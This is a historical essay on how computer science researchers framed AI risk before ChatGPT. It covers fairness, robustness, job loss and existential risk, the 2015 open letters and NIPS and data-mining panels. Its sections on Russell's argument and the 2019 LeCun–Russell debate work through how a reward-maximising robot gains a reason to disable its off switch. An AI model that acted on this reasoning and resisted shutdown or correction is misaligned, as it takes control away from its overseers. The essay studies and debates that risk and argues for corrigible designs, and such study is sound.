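# How mainstream computer science researchers framed AI safety before large language models

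## The research communities, the period and the four ways of describing AI risk

Between about 2015 and late 2022, academic researchers in machine learning and data mining described the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) in four main ways. Some warned that automated decisions would treat people unfairly. Others worried about unreliable systems that work in the laboratory but fail on the road or under attack. Some expected machines to take people's jobs, and some thought that very capable AI could escape human control and perhaps cause human extinction. Researchers mostly reserved the term "AI safety" for loss of control and parts of the work on reliability. The other dangers went by other names, and different researchers often studied them.

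### The research communities

Computer scientists announce many of their results at annual conferences, so the easiest way to identify the field's mainstream is to look at who publishes at the big ones. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) treats NeurIPS (NIPS until 2018), ICML, ICLR and AAAI as central to AI, and adds the main conferences on language processing, such as ACL and EMNLP. The main conference for data mining is KDD. Here, a mainstream researcher is anyone who publishes at these conferences, whatever their opinions. That includes Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, and a doctoral student with one paper on image recognition, but not the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to spread the idea of extinction by AI.

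Machine learning and data mining share many methods but developed around different tasks. A machine learning researcher builds a system that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules, and usually judges it by how well it predicts new cases. A data miner searches a large dataset, often business records, for useful patterns that were previously unknown. Data mining was already helping companies catch credit card fraud and officials find duplicate welfare claims when Fayyad, Piatetsky-Shapiro and Smyth surveyed the young field in *From Data Mining to Knowledge Discovery in Databases* (1996). Such records are about people, which is probably why discrimination came up early among data miners. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) traces the growing awareness of bias in data-driven systems to data miners, citing a 2008 KDD paper on "discrimination-aware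 data mining".

Fairness researchers later built their own conferences. A workshop grew into the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), and a second conference, AIES, covered AI ethics more broadly. Researchers worried about loss of control had nothing comparable. In 2021 Andrus and colleagues found that they met in workshops and panels at NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI, and *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) still reports no peer-reviewed conference devoted to safety alone. Anyone counting papers will therefore miss safety papers unless they search for them specifically, whereas fairness papers are concentrated in a few proceedings.

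Researchers in the two groups also write mostly with others in their own group. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 papers from 2020 to 2025 by keyword and found that, by this measure, 83% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. But about half of the authors with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both, so the groups are more separate in their collaborations than in their subject matter. Half of those years fall after ChatGPT, so the 83% figure is only a rough guide to the earlier period.

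### Four framings

In communication research, a framing is a way of describing a problem. Entman (1993) argues that writers frame a subject by selecting some parts of it and making them stand out, which promotes a particular definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. A framing of AI risk specifies what goes wrong, whom it affects, when it happens and who should fix it. Two researchers can agree on the facts about a face recognition system and still frame it differently, one as a product that discriminates and the other as a model that fails outside its training data.

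The best-known case of unfairness comes from American courts, where some judges see a computer-generated score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that one such system wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk far more often than white ones. The harm is already happening to defendants who wait in jail for trial. Andrus and colleagues say that the investigation, along with legal arguments that such systems could violate anti-discrimination law, sped up the research. Lawyers and the computer scientists who design and check the models are responsible for responding.

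Unreliability looks more like an engineering fault. Russell said on an Aventine podcast that when researchers checked what image recognition systems were relying on, they often found that the systems did just as well with only a few pixels from the border of the picture and no object at all. The systems had learned which backgrounds go with which objects. A car that recognises stop signs by the sky behind them will work until the sky changes, endangering passengers and pedestrians. Such a car lacks robustness, the ability to keep working when inputs are unusual, shifted or deliberately altered. This danger begins on the day a product ships, and engineers are expected to respond to it.

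The risk of job loss runs from the present to a few decades ahead, and most of the experts on it are outside computer science. Lanier (2014), a computer scientist, pointed out in *The Myth Of AI* that translation software works by matching phrases against huge collections of human translations, which companies must refresh daily as slang and news change. Translators' pay had fallen severely even though the software still needed their work, and Lanier saw the same thing happening to musicians and photographers. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, set out research questions "spanning areas from economics to psychology", including which jobs would go first, what would happen to wages and whether a basic income would help. Andrus and colleagues' map of the socially minded AI subfields has one organised around extinction,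 one around inequity and one around accidents, but none around work.

Existential risk means human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. The danger is a very capable machine that pursues the wrong goal and that nobody can stop, and it would harm everyone. Researchers who take this risk seriously usually connect it with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks people can, so they place it decades away or at some unknown date. They expect AI researchers to respond by building systems differently from the start.

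A single document could use several framings. In an article that first appeared in 2015, Russell and colleagues listed unemployment and robustness among their short-term priorities and the control of superhuman systems among the long-term ones. They had no heading for algorithmic discrimination, but they mentioned race, class and gender when discussing the unequal incomes that automation might bring.

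"Near-term" and "long-term" became the usual shorthand for the split between harms from existing systems and harms from much more capable ones. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected that the labels combine four separate questions: how advanced the system is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are and how extreme they are. An algorithm in use today might entrench an inequality that lasts for generations, and neither label fits that case. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) adds that "near-term" can sound belittling, as if people who worry about bias were short-sighted, even though bias will be around for the foreseeable future. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make other existential risks worse. The labels are still useful for describing how researchers grouped themselves, but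 less useful for classifying the risks.

### Russell's misaligned-objective argument

The most influential case for existential risk from inside computer science concerns a system that makes very good decisions in pursuit of a goal that differs from what people want. The system need not be conscious or malicious. Russell (2014) made this case in *Of myths and moonshine*, a short contribution to the online debate around Lanier's essay. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* gives the two premises. First, the goal may not match human values, which are very difficult to pin down. Second, any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help it finish its task.

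Russell then put the first premise in mathematical terms. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad. In the same way, King Midas got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold, and could no longer eat.

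The reason for the extremes is that the variables usually draw on the same limited resources, and an optimiser loses nothing by taking from a variable that its objective leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked this out formally and gave a social media feed as an example. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four values may add up to at most 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers put only revenue and engagement into the objective. Here *n* is 4 and *k* is 2. Suppose that the feed starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and that no value can fall below zero:

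| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Objective (first two) | Full value (all four) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The full value rises at first. The squares add up to only 80 at the start, which is below the limit, so revenue and engagement can gain more than diversity and well-being lose. From the midpoint on, diversity and well-being lose more than revenue and engagement gain, and the full value falls from its peak of 20 to below where it began. The objective rises throughout, so a designer who watched only that number would see steady progress.

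Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this is general. If an objective leaves something out and always counts more of each listed item as better, then any optimisation that settles will leave everything outside the objective at its lowest possible level. The harm depends on how low that level is. Under a further condition, roughly that the feasible states above any given level of value form a bounded set, a low enough minimum pushes the full value below any chosen level.

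The harm from a badly chosen objective depends largely on whether people can correct it. A feed with no diversity is a poor product, but the company can rewrite its objective next week. In the same model, regular correction of this sort does leave the designer better off. Russell's second premise turns a poor product into a catastrophe, because a system with a reason to resist correction removes that remedy. A sceptic can therefore accept all of the arithmetic, doubt that machines will resist, and see an ordinary design problem. Russell and colleagues used an ordinary example for their short-term agenda, a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to collect as much dirt as possible and so empties its bin onto the floor to clean up the same dirt again.

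They also argued that a "non-negligible" probability of very capable AI is enough to justify some research, just as a small chance of fire is enough to justify insuring a house. To warn against confident dismissal, they cited Ernest Rutherford, who called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived the chain reaction. The insurance argument supports a modest budget but gives little help in ranking this risk against harms that are certain.

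Researchers continued to discuss the argument for years. Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine learning researchers about an excerpt of it in their survey *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, still argued that nobody can specify objectives "completely and correctly", and proposed machines that remain uncertain about what people want.

### From 2012 to ChatGPT

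In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network called AlexNet in ImageNet, an image recognition contest, and beat the other entries by a wide margin. Neural networks with many layers, or "deep learning", soon dominated the field. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about what would happen if people built an intellect far beyond their own, and how they might keep it under control. According to the University of Georgia's *Super-AI years away, if ever, but people still worry* (2015), Bostrom saw some likelihood of people building one within the century, and many of the book's scenarios end in the destruction of humanity. The book became the main text of the extinction framing, and public figures and computer scientists were soon arguing over it in the press.

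In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could write passable prose on almost any subject by repeatedly predicting the next word. It released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

By the end of 2022, people who worked on language had been arguing about language models for years. ChatGPT changed who was in the argument and what it was about. Until then, a machine learning researcher who gave an opinion on human-level AI was mostly talking about a hypothetical machine. Afterwards, anyone could question a system that seemed at least a little like human-level AI, and journalists, ministers and students all wanted experts' opinions. In 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study based on interviews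 with expert signatories, recounts that Russell asked a researcher familiar with GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, whether it had developed goals of its own. The researcher answered, "We have no idea." Opinions from 2023 onwards mix older convictions with reactions to particular products, so they are a poor guide to what the same people thought in 2018.

The different kinds of evidence for the earlier years measure different things. Open letters and press statements record what researchers were willing to say in public. Conference programmes show which topics organisers made room for, and technical papers show what people spent their working time on. Forecasts, chiefly about jobs, show which harms people tried to quantify. Counts of papers measure volume, but depend heavily on the choice of keywords. Surveys reach people who never sign letters, but their results depend on who replies. When the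 University of Georgia's AI institute polled people associated with it in the winter of 2015, 32% of about 70 respondents expected AI to become a significant threat to human existence, while 9 of the 11 current and former faculty members among them did not. The institute called the poll unscientific. Interviews give reasons where surveys give percentages, but their samples are small. Histories explain how the communities formed, though hindsight can distort these accounts as well as inform them.

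## Open letters, press statements and public debates

Well-known researchers' signed statements and comments to journalists are the easiest evidence to find. Between 2015 and 2019, these researchers issued several joint statements about the dangers of AI, and people who disagreed sharply with each other in interviews often signed the same statements.

### The joint statements

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, invited AI researchers, economists and lawyers to a private conference in Puerto Rico. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from CRASSH, a University of Cambridge research centre, names the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) as co-organiser and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as the funder. An open letter followed, which had over 70 signatures when CSER's *Open Letter for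 Robust AI Research* (2015) announced it on 11 January, and eventually more than 8,000.

Signing the 2015 open letter on AI did not commit anyone to a view about extinction. In the letter, Russell and colleagues recommended research to make AI "robust and beneficial" while "avoiding potential pitfalls". The words "risk" and "superintelligence" do not appear in it. Nobody in the field opposes its plainest demand, that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three of the researchers behind deep learning, could therefore sign alongside Bostrom, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

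The attached article on research priorities, by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, gave the details. Its computer science part has four headings, which Russell and colleagues explained in engineering terms. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validity means checking that the specification was the right one. Security means protection against tampering. Control concerns the question "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" The article uses all four headings for both the short term and the long term. Under control, for example, it discusses how a self-driving car should hand over to its driver in the short term and a system that avoids being switched off in the long term. The agenda could therefore be supported both by engineers who cared only about cars and by people who feared superintelligence. Critics still called it "anti-AI", a label that Russell and colleagues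 rejected.

Musk took the letter as an endorsement of AI safety. Within days he promised $10 million for research. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". In July FLI chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million, including $1,186,000 from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Some of the money went to people who worried about superintelligence, such as Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Other grants went to Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), to study how systems can detect that they are failing in a new situation, and to Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University, for work on systems that explain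 their decisions.

Neither project requires a belief in superintelligence, and Veloso did not believe in it. That same week the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, held a debate on whether AI was a threat. According to FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?*, Veloso told the audience that she did not think a machine combining all the human abilities was "within the future". The number of funded teams is therefore a poor measure of how many researchers feared extinction.

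Dietterich and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, a former AAAI president, were more willing than the letter to rank the dangers. Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), in *Rise of Concerns About AI*, an opinion article for a leading computing magazine, wanted computer scientists to keep studying loss of control, even if the risks seemed "very small and far in the future". But the two of them thought it more important for the field to work on five nearer risks:

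- programming errors and failures in unforeseen situations
- cyberattacks, including tampering with the data that a system learns from
- the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem, in which a system carries out an instruction too literally
- sudden handovers between machine and person, which had already contributed to airline accidents
- effects on jobs and the distribution of wealth

Dietterich and Horvitz's example of a machine that takes instructions too literally is a car that drives at 125 mph when told to reach the airport as quickly as possible. They wrote that many stories of runaway superintelligence are variations on this theme. The problem is close to Russell's misaligned objective, but they treated it as an engineering problem that researchers were already working on. Their list of risks does not include discrimination.

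A second FLI letter was about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Russell and the AI researcher Toby Walsh announced it on 28 July 2015 at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers among the first signatories, and Stop Killer Robots (2015), a campaign for a ban, later reported 2,981. The danger does not fit well into any of the four framings, because the weapons would do what their owners wanted. Signatories only had to accept that such weapons were feasible "within years, not decades" and that an arms race would make them the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) also appealed to the field's interests, warning that AI weapons could cause "a major public backlash against AI".

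Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a series of reports planned to run for a century, began in December 2014. Its founders had listed loss of control as a subject for study. The first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), instead examined eight areas of city life, including transport, healthcare and employment. In *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence*, Grosz and Stone (2018) wrote that general intelligence, though often mentioned in the media, is "much further from realization" than specialised systems. In an article also titled *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the data-mining news site KDnuggets repeated the first report's main reassurance, that there was "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind".

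At least four of the AI100 report's 17 authors, including Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, had signed the 2015 letter. This was consistent, because the letter called for research on a danger and the report denied that the danger was "imminent". The report was also the first of these statements to ask for more research on fairness, in a passage that *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)* reproduces.

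In January 2017 FLI held another conference, at Asilomar in California, and published 23 principles that at least 90% of the participants had supported. The principles covered subjects that the 2015 letter had left out, with one calling for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks" and another advising against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. The planning need only be "commensurate with their expected impact", so a researcher who expected almost no impact could support the principle while doing almost no planning.

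### The sceptics' arguments

Researchers were blunter in interviews. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who was then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, thought the danger was too far off. In February 2015 he told Splinter, for *The case against killer robots*, that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said it might become a problem in hundreds or thousands of years, but "I don't know how to productively work on that". In March 2016 Ng repeated the comparison in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) and said other people were welcome to start committees on the subject, as long as he did not have to join one.

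Few others put the danger centuries away. At a gathering at Google in 2015, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus guessed that general AI was at least 20 to 40 years off. HuffPost's *Future of AI at SciFoo 2015* (2015) records that he had worn a T-shirt with a wavy pattern and the words "Don't worry killer robot, I am a starfish", because image recognition programs confused such patterns with starfish. LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, gave an estimate of decades in Castellanos (2017), *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*. Hinton said "no sooner than 2070" in Raffi Khatchadourian's *The Doomsday Invention* (New Yorker, November 2015), and expected political systems to use the technology to terrorise people.

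Russell also thought that there were "probably decades" left, so he mainly disagreed with most of the sceptics about whether anyone could do useful work so early. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he replied to Ng that AI research was already like a project to move humanity to Mars that had not considered what people would breathe when they arrived. Dietterich's grant gives Russell some support, since work on unforeseen situations could begin in 2015. Ng could fairly reply that this was ordinary robustness research, which was justified without the threat of superintelligence.

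LeCun was calm for a different reason. In September 2015 he told the BBC that people harm each other because of drives such as self-preservation, and that there was "absolutely no reason to build robots that have the same kind of drives" (Wakefield, 2015, *Intelligent Machines*). In *Inside the Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2016), he said that robots would not have a self-preservation instinct "unless we build it into them".

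Russell answered this argument in June 2016 in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* He argued that a robot instructed only to fetch coffee cannot do so once someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch even though nobody gave it an instinct to survive. LeCun had also argued, in a Facebook post of February 2016, that a robot takeover would require "a conjunction of many stupid engineering mistakes", like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine and no brakes. Muehlhauser (2016) objected in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* that LeCun was arguing against a malevolent machine, which nobody he knew of was worried about. Much of the post does argue against malevolent machines, but the remark about brakes applies just as well to a machine without malice.

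Sceptics also complained that talk of extinction distracted people from nearer dangers, though they did not agree on which ones. Ng was most worried about jobs. He expected machines to displace workers much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers, and suggested a basic income or paying people to study. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, pointed to trading programs that could crash the economy and power grids that could overreact to fluctuations and shut down. Hardly anyone mentioned discrimination. Even Max Tegmark, FLI's president, complained when announcing the grants that the Terminator scenario "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI".

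Russell replied that present and future dangers have a common cause in misaligned objectives. His examples in 2019 were social media feeds that maximise clicks and Google's photo software, which in 2015 had labelled the Black software developer Jacky Alciné and a friend as gorillas. Software that minimises its total number of errors counts this error the same as mistaking one breed of dog for another, although it does far more harm. This was one of the few attempts to explain unfairness by misaligned objectives, and it succeeds only partly, because a system may also misclassify Black people when its training data contain too few pictures of them, and a better objective does not correct that shortage.

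At the ITIF debate, the think tank's president, Robert Atkinson, accused panellists of Luddism and warned that "apocalyptical terms" could turn people against a technology that might relieve world hunger. Nate Soares, MIRI's director, said that nobody was asking researchers to stop. Russell compared AI with nuclear weapons and climate change, which people had also brought on themselves through innovation, and said that the outcome "depends on whether or not we make it a threat". The roboticist Ronald Arkin criticised his own profession, telling the audience, "We are an arrogant crew". Afterwards he suggested that applicants for US government research grants should explain the social implications of their work. Five years later, NeurIPS began to ask its authors for something similar.

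In insideBIGDATA's *Dispelling the Killer AI Myth*, data scientist Daniel Gutierrez wanted experts to speak up against the idea of killer AI. He wrote that nobody deeply involved in AI supported the idea, and quoted Ng, LeCun, Littman and Etzioni as proof. But Russell had publicly supported it for more than a year, and LeCun and Etzioni had signed the 2015 letter. Gutierrez was right that the most famous people warning about AI, such as Hawking and Musk, were not AI researchers, but that doesn't mean all AI researchers disagreed with them.

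### The 2019 exchange about the off switch

On 26 September 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published *Don’t Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American, arguing that intelligence does not by itself create a drive to dominate. LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the long argument that followed in the comments. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that machines with very different goals will share some intermediate ones, such as staying switched on.

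Russell began with a toy version of the coffee robot, which he described as a Markov decision process. This is a standard way to write down a decision problem by listing the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probabilities of the results and the reward for each result. The best policy earns the most reward on average. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee and nothing for anything else. There is a 1% chance that a person will switch it off on the way, and it has a button that disables the person without reducing its reward. The robot earns 0.99 on average if it ignores the button and 1 if it presses it, so it presses the button. It would do the same for any chance of being switched off above zero. Russell stressed that the robot has no hatred and no survival instinct, "nothing except the desire to fetch the coffee successfully".

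Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. In the same example, if pressing the button brings a 5% chance that other people will stop the robot, pressing earns only 0.95 and the robot should not press it. Both calculations are correct. Russell's proves that a machine can have a reason to resist without any built-in drive, which LeCun had been denying since 2015, and Zador's shows that the risk of retaliation can outweigh that reason. But Zador also suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone, and Russell pointed out that people want to avoid this too.

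LeCun gave five reasons not to worry:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to stay on.
2. Only "unbelievably stupid" designers would give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.
3. Competent designers would make sure that they could add to the objective later, if the machine behaved badly.
4. Even a super-intelligent machine is open to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a person.
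5. A second machine built only to stop the first would win, because specialised machines always beat general ones.

The coffee argument holds only for tasks that end. Managing investments has no end point, and even the coffee robot has a reason to resist being switched off until it has delivered the cup. Physical weakness is a real limit, but it does not determine who would win a fight. The claim about specialised machines is unsupported. LeCun later suggested that equally powerful AI systems could also set the objectives of other machines. Bengio doubted this on technical grounds. He noted that when researchers train one network to judge the output of another, the judging network tends to be biased, so they do not use it as the objective.

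Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher who had also won one of the 2015 grants, asked why anyone would build machines that were not aligned with human values. "That's what we are doing, all the time", Stuart Russell answered, because the textbook method is to fix an objective and build a machine to optimise it. Yann LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before. Russell thought this proved his point, since a company full of experts had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, but LeCun thought the mistake unremarkable because the company had noticed it and changed the objective.

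The Facebook case supports Russell's point that people easily choose a bad objective and LeCun's point that they can recover from one. But people could correct this objective because the software did nothing to stop them. A machine that plans ahead has a reason to stop people from changing its objective or switching it off, since either would keep it from pursuing its current objective. LeCun thought that "simple terms in the objective" would prevent this. In 2015 Russell and colleagues had described designing "corrigible" systems, meaning systems that accept correction, as an open research problem, and nothing in the thread shows that anyone had solved it.

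Late in the exchange, LeCun made a better point. He wrote that AI systems of the time learn in advance and then carry out their task without referring to the objective, so they have no way to depart from it spontaneously. This was a fair description of most AI in 2019, and it means that Russell's argument did not apply to those systems. His argument applies only to a machine that plans towards a fixed objective giving no weight to people's wish to switch it off, can foresee being switched off, and has a way to prevent this that sets back its objective less than the risk of being switched off does. Such a machine would resist because resisting serves its objective better. The coffee example does not show whether anyone would build such a machine or whether it would succeed.

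Russell's own remedy was to change the first condition by making the machine uncertain about what people want. For example, a robot might think its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it goes ahead regardless, the expected value is 6 − 4 = 2. If it lets the owner decide, and the owner stops the plan only when it is bad, the expected value is 6, so the robot does better with the off switch working. If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, letting the owner decide is worth 6 − 10*e*, which beats going ahead only when *e* is below 40%. A robot that is certain its plan is good also gains nothing by asking.

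Bengio, who tried to summarise both sides fairly, liked this approach. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk to humanity's existence. Bengio did not expect very capable machines soon, but thought it was "not too early to start thinking about these issues". He also worried about people releasing dangerous AI out of greed, and about power concentrating in a few companies and governments. By the end, LeCun agreed that nobody can foresee all the consequences of an objective and that designers must be able to update it. He still disagreed about how likely people were to accidentally build a powerful machine whose objective nobody could change. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, a later assessment, concludes that the participants did not significantly change their minds.

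### Ford's interviews and the limits of famous names

Martin Ford, a writer known for a book on automation and unemployment, interviewed 23 people, including Hinton, Bengio, LeCun, Russell, Ng and Bostrom, for *Architects of Intelligence* (2018). He discussed jobs, weapons and loss of control with them, and asked each of them by what year there would be at least a 50% chance of AGI. Eighteen gave a date. The average was 2099, but the answers ranged from 2029, from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, to 2200, from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, so the average is not much use as a forecast. The interviews are more useful for showing how the same person could dismiss one danger and take another seriously, though Ford chose whom to interview.

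Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all signed the 2015 letter, but their views have since diverged. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and in 2025 he signed FLI's call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) and now works mainly on preventing loss of control. LeCun still considers the fear of extinction greatly exaggerated.

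Statements by famous people are even weaker evidence of what everyone else thought. Journalists kept interviewing the same few people, so LeCun's remark about drives appears in one interview after another and can look like the opinion of a whole profession. The answers also depended on the questions. The BBC asked LeCun about Musk, Hawking and killer robots, and he talked about killer robots. If the interviewer had asked about biased software, the published record of his worries might look quite different. Employers may also have influenced what researchers said, since Ng and LeCun both ran research for companies that sold products based on AI. The open letters are limited evidence too, because nobody counted the researchers who read them and declined to sign. In 2016, Etzioni tried to avoid some of these problems by polling senior AI researchers.

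People who spoke less to journalists left only a few records of their views. Matthew Rahtz, a student in Zurich, described two years in the field in *Truth in the ‘Killer Robots’ Angle?* (2017), an essay for a newsletter read by AI researchers. Rahtz had started out "unequivocally excited" but had since developed "a persistent sense of unease", which the essay attributes to economists, philosophers and the mass media, without mentioning colleagues.

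## Conference panels and workshops

Interviews record what a few famous researchers told journalists. Conference programmes involve more people, because someone has to propose a panel or workshop, a committee has to accept it and reviewers have to choose the papers. Committees reject many proposals. For NeurIPS 2022, Sedghi, Lin and colleagues accepted 63 of 106 workshop proposals. A programme is therefore good evidence of what organisers and reviewers would allow, but poor evidence of what the audience believed, since people also attend workshops to argue with the speakers or because a friend is speaking.

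### Algorithms Among Us

On 10 December 2015, Adrian Weller, Michael Osborne and Murray Shanahan held a six-hour symposium at NIPS in Montreal on the effects of machine learning on society. Osborne was already known for forecasting job losses. In *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*, Krakovna (2015) put attendance at the whole conference at almost 4,000, nearly double the year before.

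The organisers' announcement, Imperial College London's *Algorithms Among Us*, named four themes: privacy, military robotics, employment and liability. Discrimination was not among them, although NIPS had hosted a workshop on it a year earlier. The organisers wanted to protect people inside and outside the field from the consequences of its work. They also said researchers had to join the public debate "so as not to become the victim of it", as they thought geneticists had.

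The timetable in CSER's *Algorithms Among Us* gave two-thirds of the programme, excluding breaks, to human-level AI, a subject that the announcement had not listed. The first 90 minutes covered near-term issues, with talks on economics and law and a panel that Osborne moderated. The other three hours were on human-level AI. Shanahan moderated a panel on whether and when anyone would build it, and after dinner Nick Bostrom and the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang gave talks. Weller then moderated a panel called "What if we succeed?", on research that might make a good outcome more likely.

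Yann LeCun did not want to talk about human-level intelligence, because he did not know "what that means really". He compared progress towards it to crossing mountains in fog, where some peaks are visible and an unknown number lie behind them. Andrew Ng repeated his comparison with overpopulation on Mars, but replaced Mars with Alpha Centauri. He argued that even superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction, cannot see five years ahead, so any longer forecast is useless. Shanahan replied that someone who knows nothing about the world beyond five years cannot rule out general AI in 20. The reply is sound, and it also counts against Ng's own guess, ten months earlier, that evil AI might become a problem in hundreds or thousands of years.

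Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called AI safety "both overblown and underemphasized". He thought the risks were less imminent than the media suggested, but that the research problems needed more people and money. The problems he listed were keeping a system's goals stable, making it safe to interrupt, containing it, and turning the thought experiments in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* into formal problems. Gary Marcus wanted researchers to prepare for better AI as well as for AGI, since security problems had already appeared. Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard pointed out that, for now, people who dislike what a system does can reprogram it.

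They also argued about interpretability, or how well people can understand why a system gave a particular answer. LeCun thought its main benefit was robustness, which better learning methods would bring anyway. Liang answered that the field had to explain its systems to the rest of the world. Cynthia Dwork, a Microsoft computer scientist who studied privacy and fairness, wanted a definition of the term before anyone drew conclusions.

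Conn (2015), in *The AI Wars*, reports that almost all the speakers agreed that AI could damage the job market, the topic on which their views were closest. Ng, though relaxed about AGI, said that "the biggest challenge is the challenge of unemployment". LeCun pointed out that the world had recovered from the job losses that followed the steam engine. Ng and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson replied that technology now changes much faster, and that people cannot learn new skills quickly enough to keep up. The panellists discussed a basic income and paying people to go back to school, but worried that money would not repair the psychological damage of unemployment. Bostrom was more optimistic, saying that aristocrats, children and retired people had always managed to enjoy life without jobs.

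Conn and Krakovna both worked for FLI, whose staff helped organise the symposium, and this affects how much their accounts can be trusted. Conn concluded that the participants disagreed mainly about when to start work on AI safety, and hardly at all about whether to do it. This conclusion suited FLI, which had just funded 37 teams to do such work. Ng's position only partly supports it, because he was glad that other people were studying the ethics of AI but did not want to spend his own time on it. The agreement about jobs is easier to believe, because FLI had much less to gain from reporting it.

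### Panels for data scientists

In 2016 the organisers of MLconf, a conference mainly for people who use machine learning in industry, asked the public how to prevent AI "from becoming a dystopian threat to humanity". Their Seattle event on 20 May then included three talks on ethics, which Burton summarised in *Ethics in Machine Learning* for the data-mining site KDnuggets. Igor Markov, who won the contest for the best answer, quoted Ng's comparison of worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, but still proposed precautions, such as limiting how far machines can copy themselves, improve themselves and draw energy. The other two speakers talked about bias instead. Estola, an engineer at the social company Meetup, told companies not to build "racist computers" and suggested accepting slightly worse predictions to avoid it. Florian Tramèr presented FairTest, a program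 that searches for unwanted links between a system's outputs and attributes such as race.

The panel at the IEEE Big Data conference in December 2017 was about bias from the start. Maurya (2018) published a near-transcript, *IEEE Big Data 2017 Panel Discussion on Bias and Transparency*. Ricardo Baeza-Yates moderated, and the panellists were Dwork, John Langford of Microsoft, Jure Leskovec of Stanford and Jeanna Matthews of Clarkson University.

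Langford was the most confident that engineers could fix the problem. He said that if someone wrote down a definition of fairness, he could convert almost any learning algorithm into one that satisfied it. Dwork objected that many definitions contradict each other. "So you have to choose one," Langford replied, and he left the choice to society. Dwork thought choosing a definition was not enough, because two systems that are each fair can produce an unfair result when they operate together.

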